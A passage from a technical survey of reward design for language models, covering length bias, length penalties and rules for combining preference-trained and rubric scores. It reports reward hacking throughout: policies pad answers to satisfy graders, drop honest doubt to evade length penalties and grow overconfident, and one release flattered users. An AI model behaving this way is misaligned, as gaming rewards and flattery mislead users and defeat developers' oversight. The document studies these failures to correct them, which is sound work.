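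Narrow rules can also transfer reasonably well when new cases resemble old ones. *AutoSpec* (2026) describes a system that learns explicit rules for blocking unsafe actions by agents. On new programming tasks from the same field as the old ones, the rules caught 91.7% of unsafe actions and flagged no safe ones. These rules block actions while an agent is running and do not train it.

A more general rule covers more cases but depends more on the grader's judgment. Mu and colleagues criticised principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" for leaving a language model to decide what counts as harm. A year later, Yuan and colleagues adopted a fairly general standard for illicit behaviour, under which an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. That standard covers schemes nobody has listed, but it is only as reliable as the grader's estimate of how much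 an answer would help someone carry them out.

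## Conciseness: answer length under each kind of reward

Length is easy to measure, so conciseness is a good test of whether preference-trained and criterion-trained rewards correct each other's errors. If a preference-trained model overrates long answers, a criterion such as "no unneeded text" should lower their scores, but in practice rubrics often favour length too. A concise answer contains only what the reader needs, which may take ten words for one question and a thousand for another.

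### How a mild taste for length grows

People often choose the longer of two answers, sometimes because it may contain more useful detail. A reward model can learn length as a cue and apply it far beyond the answers people compared. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time when it has 100 extra tokens, and we fit a Bradley–Terry model whose only input is length. The best fit adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, to the reward per 100 tokens. At that rate, the model predicts that 88% of people would prefer an answer with 500 extra tokens, even if no rater saw such a pair. The policy can then keep raising its reward by writing more.

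*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured how much of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers. On WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. The team sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the reward increase remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% for conversations with machine-made labels and 53% for technical questions labelled by upvotes.

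Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, almost as often as with the learned reward (58%). But length alone doesn't explain this result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although those answers were longer than the policy's (141 tokens, compared with 118). They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

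Longer training showed the limits of rewarding length. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, ran PPO for up to 5,000 steps, compared with at most 400 in the earlier study. Their gold standard for scoring answers was a strong preference-trained model with 34 billion parameters. When they rewarded only the number of words, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell.

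Kim and Seo then tried to reproduce the gold score with a formula. For open-ended questions, they multiplied length by a measure of non-repetition and a measure of relevance to the question. For questions with a definite answer, they dropped length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. The formula's score rose almost in step with the gold score during training, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets. The table shows results for one of these datasets. The last column measures overlap with reference answers on a large collection of language tasks.

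| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Overlap on language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Length only | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| The same, with a separate rule for definite answers | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| The 34-billion-parameter reward model | 44.0 | 17.3 |

The preference-trained model produced the best general answers but halved the score on the language tasks. Extra words probably lower an overlap score even when the answer is right, so the fall overstates the loss of ability. A long answer is still a fault when somebody has asked for a single fact. The separate rule prevented that loss but lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 4 points. Assigning questions to the two types at random lowered the overlap score to 28.4, so the benefit depended on recognising which questions needed a short answer.

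### Newer reward models can err the other way

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*. For each problem, they took a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one of similar length (171 words). A language model then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often at either length.

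| Reward model | Prefers the correct answer, concise version | Prefers the correct answer, padded version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The 2023 model barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, but it scored padded answers higher. The newer models marked padded answers down so much that they more often ranked a wrong answer higher. Some of this penalty may be deserved, because a language model can introduce mistakes when it triples the length of a solution. The newer models also don't penalize length everywhere. The Llama-based Skywork model's scores still rose with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation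 of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the 2023 model). Longer answers may be better in that benchmark, so the correlation alone doesn't prove a bias.

### Rubrics can favour length too

Most rubric criteria check whether an answer includes something, and a longer answer has more chances to include it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the average answer from the medical policy trained with a strong grader grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, while judges' ratings of the policy's conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80 out of 7. Among answers to the same prompt, length had a correlation of 0.53 with success on criteria that reward inclusion and almost zero with success on criteria about faults. These correlations are consistent with the criteria having caused the growth, but don't prove it.

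The grader can add its own bias towards length. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that research plans grew much longer early in the project. It attributes this partly to longer plans covering more rubric items and partly to language-model judges' general preference for longer text. Shan and Shao call the resulting behaviour "verbosity exploitation", in which the policy writes long answers with little substance so that they appear complete.

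Responses can also become too short. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, as the policy stopped writing out its reasoning. A policy trained with rubrics but no length penalty wrote longer and longer responses until training became unstable. Combining rubrics with a length penalty kept the length stable.

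Given these results, averaging the two kinds of score may not stop a policy from padding its answers. Suppose that, on a common scale, a paragraph of padding adds 0.4 points to the preference score and 0.2 to the rubric score. The average rises by 0.3, so training still rewards padding. If the preference-trained model instead subtracts 0.4 points, as some newer models might, the two errors partly cancel and the average falls by 0.1. Whether averaging helps therefore depends on the direction of the particular reward model's bias, which a developer has to measure on the policy's own answers.

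### What a length penalty gets wrong

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token. This example uses invented scores and a penalty of 0.5 points per 100 tokens. One person asks why a smoke alarm chirps once a minute, and another asks how to replace a kitchen tap.

| Answer | Tokens | Preference score | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: change the battery, then check the alarm's age | 120 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
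| Alarm: the same advice with a history of smoke alarms | 300 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Tap: every step | 900 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Tap: omits shutting off the water and testing for leaks | 300 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

The penalty correctly reverses the alarm ranking, putting the complete answer above the padded one, but it also puts dangerously incomplete tap instructions above the full ones. No penalty rate gets both rankings right, because it must exceed 0.28 points per 100 tokens to correct the alarm ranking but stay below 0.25 to preserve the tap ranking. The penalty per token is the same for the history of smoke alarms as for the instruction to shut off the water.

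In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty stopped the reward from improving on two of three datasets. On the third, it cut the average answer from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the shorter answers only 44% of the time.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and a current reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The policy also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether they were right.

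Training without the penalty didn't change trivia accuracy or confidence, so the penalty seems to be the cause. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty shifts reward hacking from length to another fault. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models already score them lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models scored a correct answer above a wrong one less often when the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Dropping the doubt can therefore both reduce the length penalty and raise the reward model's score. The penalty experiment used a small policy and strong penalties, so a gentler penalty on a larger model might do less damage.

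Lamparth and colleagues looked for a similar link with sycophancy. They examined eight models' responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after the team accounted for differences between models and posts. This suggests that pressure for brevity could encourage agreement, although the penalty did not measurably increase sycophancy in the training runs.

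### Fitting the penalty to the question

A penalty can instead depend on how long a good answer to the particular question is. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses

penalty = −½ min( 1, max(0, L − 2G) / 2G )

where L is the number of words in the answer and G the number in a reference answer. An answer up to twice as long as the reference loses nothing, and one at least four times as long loses the maximum of half a point. The quality score runs from 0 to 1. If the reference answers in the alarm and tap example were as long as the complete answers (with tokens counted as words), the padded alarm answer would lose 0.125 and neither tap answer would lose anything.

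This no longer penalises the tap instructions for thoroughness, but it still allows plenty of padding and requires a reference answer for every prompt. It also doesn't penalise answers that are too short, so the quality score has to detect the missing steps. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) penalises answers outside a band around the reference length, and more heavily when they are too short. It aims to imitate how people write, and matching their length makes more sense for that than for giving advice.

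Where a program or a grader can check the answer, a developer can limit the reward for brevity to correct answers. *Think Right* (2025) does this for written reasoning and compares lengths among problems of similar difficulty. The method is harder to apply to the tap question, where correctness depends on many separate steps.

Some length penalties only stop runaway answers. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which uses rubrics for medical questions, starts its penalty at 6,144 tokens. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* allows unlimited reasoning but penalises a final plan that exceeds a strict limit. A limit on the final text keeps a policy from covering every criterion by writing endlessly, but a plan under the limit can still contain padding.

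### Taking length out of the reward model

Other remedies change the preference-trained model itself. Singhal and colleagues balanced their WebGPT data so that the preferred answer was longer about as often as it was shorter. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than chance. Balancing barely changed the correlation on the conversation data, where it fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

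*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality during training. The reward model has two output heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L), and their sum must predict people's choices. An additional loss shapes the heads:

loss = | ρ(r_Q, L) | − ρ(r_L, L)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers and L is the number of tokens. The loss pushes the quality head towards zero correlation with length and the length head towards perfect correlation. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone. In the original tests, judges scored ODIN's policies higher than policies with similar answer lengths trained with a constant penalty per token.

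In later experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025), ODIN chose worse answers in best-of-n sampling than an ordinary preference-trained model did. One likely reason is that when longer answers are better on average, a quality head whose scores have zero correlation with length must give too little credit for useful detail.

Measuring the correlation between score and length across many prompts can also mislead developers, because it partly reflects differences between prompts, while the policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger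 length bias than before. ODIN also computes its correlation across a batch of prompts, so it may have the same weakness.

Fein and colleagues' own remedy works on the reward model's internal representation. They subtract the average representation of concise correct answers from that of padded correct answers, which gives a direction p for padding. They then remove that direction from the representation h of each new answer:

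h′ = h − (p · h) p

When p is scaled to length 1, this removes the component of h along p. For Malik and colleagues' model, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answers were padded and stayed about the same when they were concise. When the five reward models each chose among 64 answers, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. Answer quality improved less, with accuracy on mathematics rising from 62.1% to 62.8%. The team did not train a policy against the corrected scores.

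### Comparing answers at equal length

Judges' preference for length can also make a padded policy look better than it is. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval estimates how much the difference in length affects the judge's choices, then calculates what a policy's win rate would be if that difference were zero. Singhal and colleagues' 20-token bands are a simpler version of the same idea. *ODIN* instead plots each policy's score against its average length and compares the best scores at each length.

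These methods help developers choose between finished policies, but they don't change what training rewards. Adjusting for length can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves, as it might for the complete tap instructions. Nor would the adjustment reveal the overconfidence in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. To detect that, a developer needs separate tests of accuracy and confidence.

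### A criterion against unneeded text

A criterion such as "contains nothing the user doesn't need" comes closest to the actual goal. With it, a grader can reject an answer that includes the history of smoke alarms and accept a 900-token answer about the tap. The requirement that checklist feedback adds to every list also bans unnecessary material. A verbosity score such as ArmoRM's is a poor substitute because it measures how wordy an answer is, not whether the user needs the extra words.

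A conciseness criterion depends on how well the grader applies it, and a grader biased toward long text is likely to be lenient about padding. Suppose "no unneeded text" is worth 2 points, and a policy can earn 1 point on another criterion by adding a paragraph the user doesn't need. If the grader notices the padding 80% of the time, the policy loses 1.6 points on average, which is more than it gains. If the grader notices it only 40% of the time, the average loss is 0.8 points, so adding the paragraph increases the policy's reward.

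As in safety training, a yes-or-no verdict gives no credit for partial improvement, so a policy whose answers are all too long earns no extra reward for shortening them slightly. Grading unneeded text on a scale rewards small cuts, but the grader must make finer judgements. There still seems to be no direct comparison between such a criterion and a length penalty with the same policy and prompts, so the main argument for the criterion is the known faults of the alternatives.

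## How to combine the two scores

A second score helps only if it can change which answers training reinforces, and that depends on how the developer combines it with the first. If the developer adds the scores, a high enough score on one quality can outweigh any failing on another. Other combining rules limit or prevent this.

Suppose separate reward models score two answers for helpfulness and safety. Both scores are relative to a reference answer that is just good enough, so a positive score means better than the reference. Answer A scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, while answer B scores 0.5 on both. If an acceptable answer has to be good enough on both counts, the combined score should rank B above A.

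| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | h + s | 2 | 1 |
| Transformed sum | log σ(h) + log σ(s) | −3.06 | −0.95 |
| Conjunction | 1 if h > 0 and s > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate | s + h if s ≥ 0, otherwise s | −3 | 1 |
| Constraint | h + λs, where λ rises while average safety is too low | 5 − 3λ | 0.5 + 0.5λ |

The equal-weight sum ranks A first. Giving safety more than about 1.29 times the weight of helpfulness would reverse the ranking, but if an equally unsafe answer had a helpfulness score of 10, the ratio would have to be above 2.71. A preference-trained score has no upper limit, so no fixed weight is large enough to reverse the ranking for every unsafe answer that training might find.

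A sum can still work well if the second score penalizes the faults that the first one rewards. Dynalize uses such a sum, subtracting half a point for each fault its grader finds. When Baldo and colleagues checked counselling replies at the end of training, the policy trained on the preference score alone averaged more than four of the listed faults per reply, while the policy trained with the penalties averaged fewer than two. The most common faults became rarer but did not disappear.

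### A sum that works like a logical "and"

The transformed sum in the table comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). They want a policy that stays close to the starting model but favours answers in proportion to their chance of being good, so they use the logarithm of that chance as the reward. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy depends on the exponential of the reward. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so when the penalty's weight is 1, training multiplies each answer's original probability by its chance of being good.

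The next step is to get that chance from a preference-trained score. Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of this as σ(r − r_ref). For several qualities, they assume that the judgements of a given answer are independent. The chance that the answer is good on every count is then the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

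reward = Σ log σ( rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ_ref(x) )

In the example, A has a 99.3% chance of being helpful enough but only a 4.7% chance of being safe enough, so its chance of being both is 4.7%. B has a 62% chance of meeting each requirement and a 39% chance of meeting both. The logarithms of these joint chances are −3.06 for A and −0.95 for B. Making A more helpful could raise its logarithm to −3.05 at most.

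The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With raw scores, the ideal policy multiplies the second answer's relative probability by about 10, even though people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01.

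However, the curve is nearly a straight line below the reference, so a less bad score can still make up for a worse one. Answers with scores of (−1, −3) and (−2, −2) get similar totals of −4.36 and −4.25. No formula for combining the scores helps if both reward models overrate the same answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, using two reward models with 220 million parameters each, one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and the other on its harmlessness comparisons. As a baseline, they tried nine weightings of the raw sum and reported the best. They then used a larger reward model to measure how often answers beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better at every distance from the starting model. At large distances, the raw sum's results declined and the gap widened. Policies trained on the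 raw sum also tended to score high on one quality and low on the other.

In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made results worse. This makes sense because the zero point of a preference-trained score is arbitrary, and the log-sigmoid bends around zero, so zero has to correspond to a meaningful score.

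The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its models were tiny by current standards, and the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. It also combined two preference-trained scores and used no rubric. But the formula can be extended to a grader that gives a probability p that an answer meets a criterion, by adding log p directly. The developer would need to set a minimum for p, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero.

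### Criteria that have to hold together

The same problem arises inside a rubric, where points for easy criteria can make up for missing an essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage from rubric training to this compensation. The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each question, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

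One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid obscuring an emergency referral with too much text. A policy can earn as many points for reminding the user to drink water as for judging urgency correctly, and the reminder is much easier to learn.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

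reward = Σ Wₖ Πqᵢ / Σ Wₖ

Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and the product runs over the criteria in that group. Each qᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i (or, when the criterion describes a fault, avoids it) and 0 otherwise. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the grader gives one verdict on it. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that earns the answer no credit for the group, such as delaying urgent care.

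For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer that fails only the first group loses all 59 points, even if it meets some of that group's criteria. But it still scores 174 out of 233, or 0.75, because the group scores are added together.

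The team also checked what each reward would encourage before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
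| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could score higher after losing its most important advice and gaining one unexplained medical term. A developer can run this kind of test on any reward, and it takes far less compute than a training run.

The results after training reflect changes to the combining rule as well as other changes. Each is an average over three runs.

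| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating of the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
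| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% but hardly changed appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the loss of appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the combining rule matters.

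Partial credit within groups worked about as well as strict conjunction, and so did a single overall rating of the original rubric, so the table does not show that strict conjunction is necessary. None of these methods scores each criterion separately and then adds up the points. The rubric's content also matters more than the paper's main argument suggests. Adding one criterion, that the answer stay on topic and suit the user, helped the weighted sum almost as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1. The team gives this result less prominence because the new criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' test.

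After training with ProRubric, the policy still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because adding material for another group still raised the total score. With a moderate KL penalty, ProRubric gave a better compromise, scoring 30.5 on coverage and 48.0 on appropriateness. With the same penalty, the weighted sum scored 27.7 on coverage and 27.9 on appropriateness.

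The team avoided the problem by fine-tuning the model to imitate answers that had the best rubric score out of six samples. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and HealthBench results were about equal to ProRubric's. This model lost accuracy on medical and scientific multiple-choice tests, but the result suggests that a weighted sum can be safe for choosing among a few answers and harmful as a target for long training.

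The damage also varied by field. A separate test scored 200 prompts per field on four general criteria, including whether the answer contained only useful material. The table shows the change from the untrained model:

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell in every field except writing, and the team can't explain the exception. In dialogue, judges who compared whole answers without a rubric preferred the trained policy despite its lower score. The case for grouping is therefore strongest in fields like medicine, where one decision can matter more than the rest of the answer.

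A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored all of these answers. Its scores agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 and 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure). DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, which might have favoured the method, but using groups written by another model changed appropriateness by less than 2 points.

### Gates

With a gate, one score counts only if another reaches a threshold t:

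gated score = r₁ if r₂ ≥ t, otherwise 0

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the policy quickly learned to favor short answers over correct ones. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

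The team then gated the length reward, giving it only to correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the team's own training method, accuracy on the AIME competition was 57.7% with the gate and 53.1% without it. The model had scored 55.4% before training, so only the gated version improved on it. However, 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit with the gate, compared with 0.2% without it and 85.6% before training. The gate also made the effect of the length weight more predictable, since lowering the weight now steadily relaxed the limit.

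Both rewards in this experiment came from simple programs. A gate that depends on a language-model grader is riskier, because one wrong verdict can remove or restore the whole gated score. Strict conjunction has the same weakness.

Preference-trained scores can be negative, so failing the safety check can raise the reward if the gate replaces an unsafe answer's helpfulness score with 0. For example, a poor but safe answer might score −2 for helpfulness, which is lower than the 0 given to an unsafe answer. The developer can avoid this by rescaling helpfulness to between 0 and 1, as OpenAI's safe-completion training does before multiplying the two scores, or by giving failed answers a value below any ordinary score.

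### A constraint that sets its own weight

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to say how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, maximise helpfulness while keeping the average harmfulness of answers below a limit. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the quantity to maximise is the average of

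r(x, y) − λ ( c(x, y) − d )

where r is the helpfulness score, c is a cost that rises with harm and d is the limit on its average. The multiplier λ is the current price of harm. Training raises it while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also handle images, gives the update as

log λ_new = log λ + α λ J

where J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and α sets the speed of adjustment. With λ at 1 and α at 0.1, an excess of 0.5 raises λ to 1.05, and an average cost 0.5 below the limit reduces it to 0.95.

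At any moment this is an ordinary weighted sum, so in the opening example A still ranks first while λ is below 1.29. The constraint also applies to the average cost. If A has a cost of 3, B has a cost of −0.5 and the limit is 0, a policy can give answer A one time in seven and still meet the constraint exactly. Dai and colleagues first stated the constraint for every answer, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this weakness, including HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the policy meets the safety limit, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

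Safe RLHF had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels. The labels set the zero point of its score, so harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below. Replacing the cost model with a plain safety classifier made the policy much less harmless.

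The team applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. The share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful than the original. Later rounds also added new labels and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the multiplier.

A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the learned multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations. The test included no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

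### Choosing weights and matching scales

Developers who use a sum still need to choose its weights. They can set them by hand or fit them to answers whose correct order they know, as OpenAI did for its rule-based rewards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose a shortcut that needs no fitting. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules and found that rules whose ratings were spread evenly over the scale were worse at predicting which answer people preferred. Entropy (H) measures this spread, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.93. Each rule's weight therefore falls as its entropy rises:

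wₖ = exp(−Hₖ / τ) / Σ exp(−Hⱼ / τ)

The constant τ, which the team set to 2, controls how much the weights differ. A rule that almost always gets the same rating has an entropy near 0, while one that gets five ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. If these were the only two rules, their weights would be 0.69 and 0.31, respectively.

On RewardBench's safety questions, these weights gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network that learned the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five sets of questions. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with the combined reward.

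The shortcut also gives the largest possible weight to a rule that rates every answer the same, because such a rule has zero entropy, even though it can't distinguish any answers. A rule that spreads its ratings evenly can be excellent if it gives the good answers high ratings. The correlation found in these ten rules may not hold for criteria in general, so a developer should check each criterion's accuracy before relying on it.

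Even well-chosen weights can fail if the scores have different scales. Suppose a policy generates four answers with preference scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and rubric scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The two scores rank the answers in opposite orders, but their sums are 2.9, 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3, in the same order as the preference scores. Once GRPO rescales these sums, training is identical to using the preference score alone.

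Liu and colleagues rescale each reward separately within the group before adding them:

advantage = Σ wₖ ( rₖ − mean of rₖ ) / ( standard deviation of rₖ )

They then rescale the totals across the whole batch. In the example, the two signals cancel exactly, so none of the four answers gains an advantage. The method also preserves differences that GRPO loses. When two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards and one earns neither, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Rescaling each reward separately gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

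In tests of software tool use, separate rescaling raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. These gains are modest, and programs could again check the rewards. With a language-model grader, separate rescaling could amplify noise. If four answers get rubric scores of 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the method gives those differences as much weight as a spread from 0.3 to 0.9. Sparrow avoids this by rescaling with a running average over many prompts, which keeps nearly equal scores nearly equal.

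Putting the two scores on the same scale gives the weights their intended effect, but the combined score is still a sum, so a score far above average on one model can offset a below-average score on the other.

### How a new signal weakened an old one

Adding a reward to a sum also changes the influence of the rewards already there. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

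OpenAI did not publish its formula, but an example shows how giving user feedback more weight can favor flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If feedback has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer leads by 0.25. At a weight of 1, the flattering answer leads by 0.5, even though the primary reward is unchanged.

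Adding a second score weakens the primary one when the algorithm rescales the total, as GRPO does, even if the second score is pure noise. If the two scores are independent and have the same standard deviation, their sum has a standard deviation 1.41 times as large, so after rescaling the primary score has only 71% of its former influence.

In its early assessment, OpenAI didn't blame user feedback alone, but its account shows that testing each reward separately is not enough. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model. Training had already made the model better at getting thumbs-ups from users it flattered, so approval from similar users could not reveal the fault.

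### What developers report using

Meta trained its 2023 Llama 2 chat models with two preference-trained reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt carried a safety tag or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A very helpful answer therefore could not make up for a low safety score. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example of developers having to balance the two goals by hand, which makes the method harder to adapt to new uses.

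Technical reports from 2025 mostly describe choosing the reward by prompt type. DeepSeek-R1 used rules to check answers in mathematics, code and logic, and preference-trained reward models for general requests. Its helpfulness reward scored only the final answer, while its harmlessness reward also scored the written reasoning. Qwen3 used rules for tasks such as following exact instructions, a grader that compared responses with a reference answer where one existed, and a reward model trained on human preferences for the rest.

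Other developers moved towards using written criteria to judge answers to open-ended prompts. Kimi K2's training used automatic checks where possible, and for subjective requests the model compared pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 was released in December 2025, and its training used a separate rubric for each general prompt, with a language model grading the answers. Baldo and colleagues also cite later work from both companies as part of this shift.

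Using only one reward for each type of prompt avoids having to match the two scales within a prompt, since the policy's answers to that prompt are all compared on the same score. However, neither score can then correct the other. For example, if a preference-trained model scores flattering answers to personal questions too highly, a strict checker used only for mathematics will not lower their reward.
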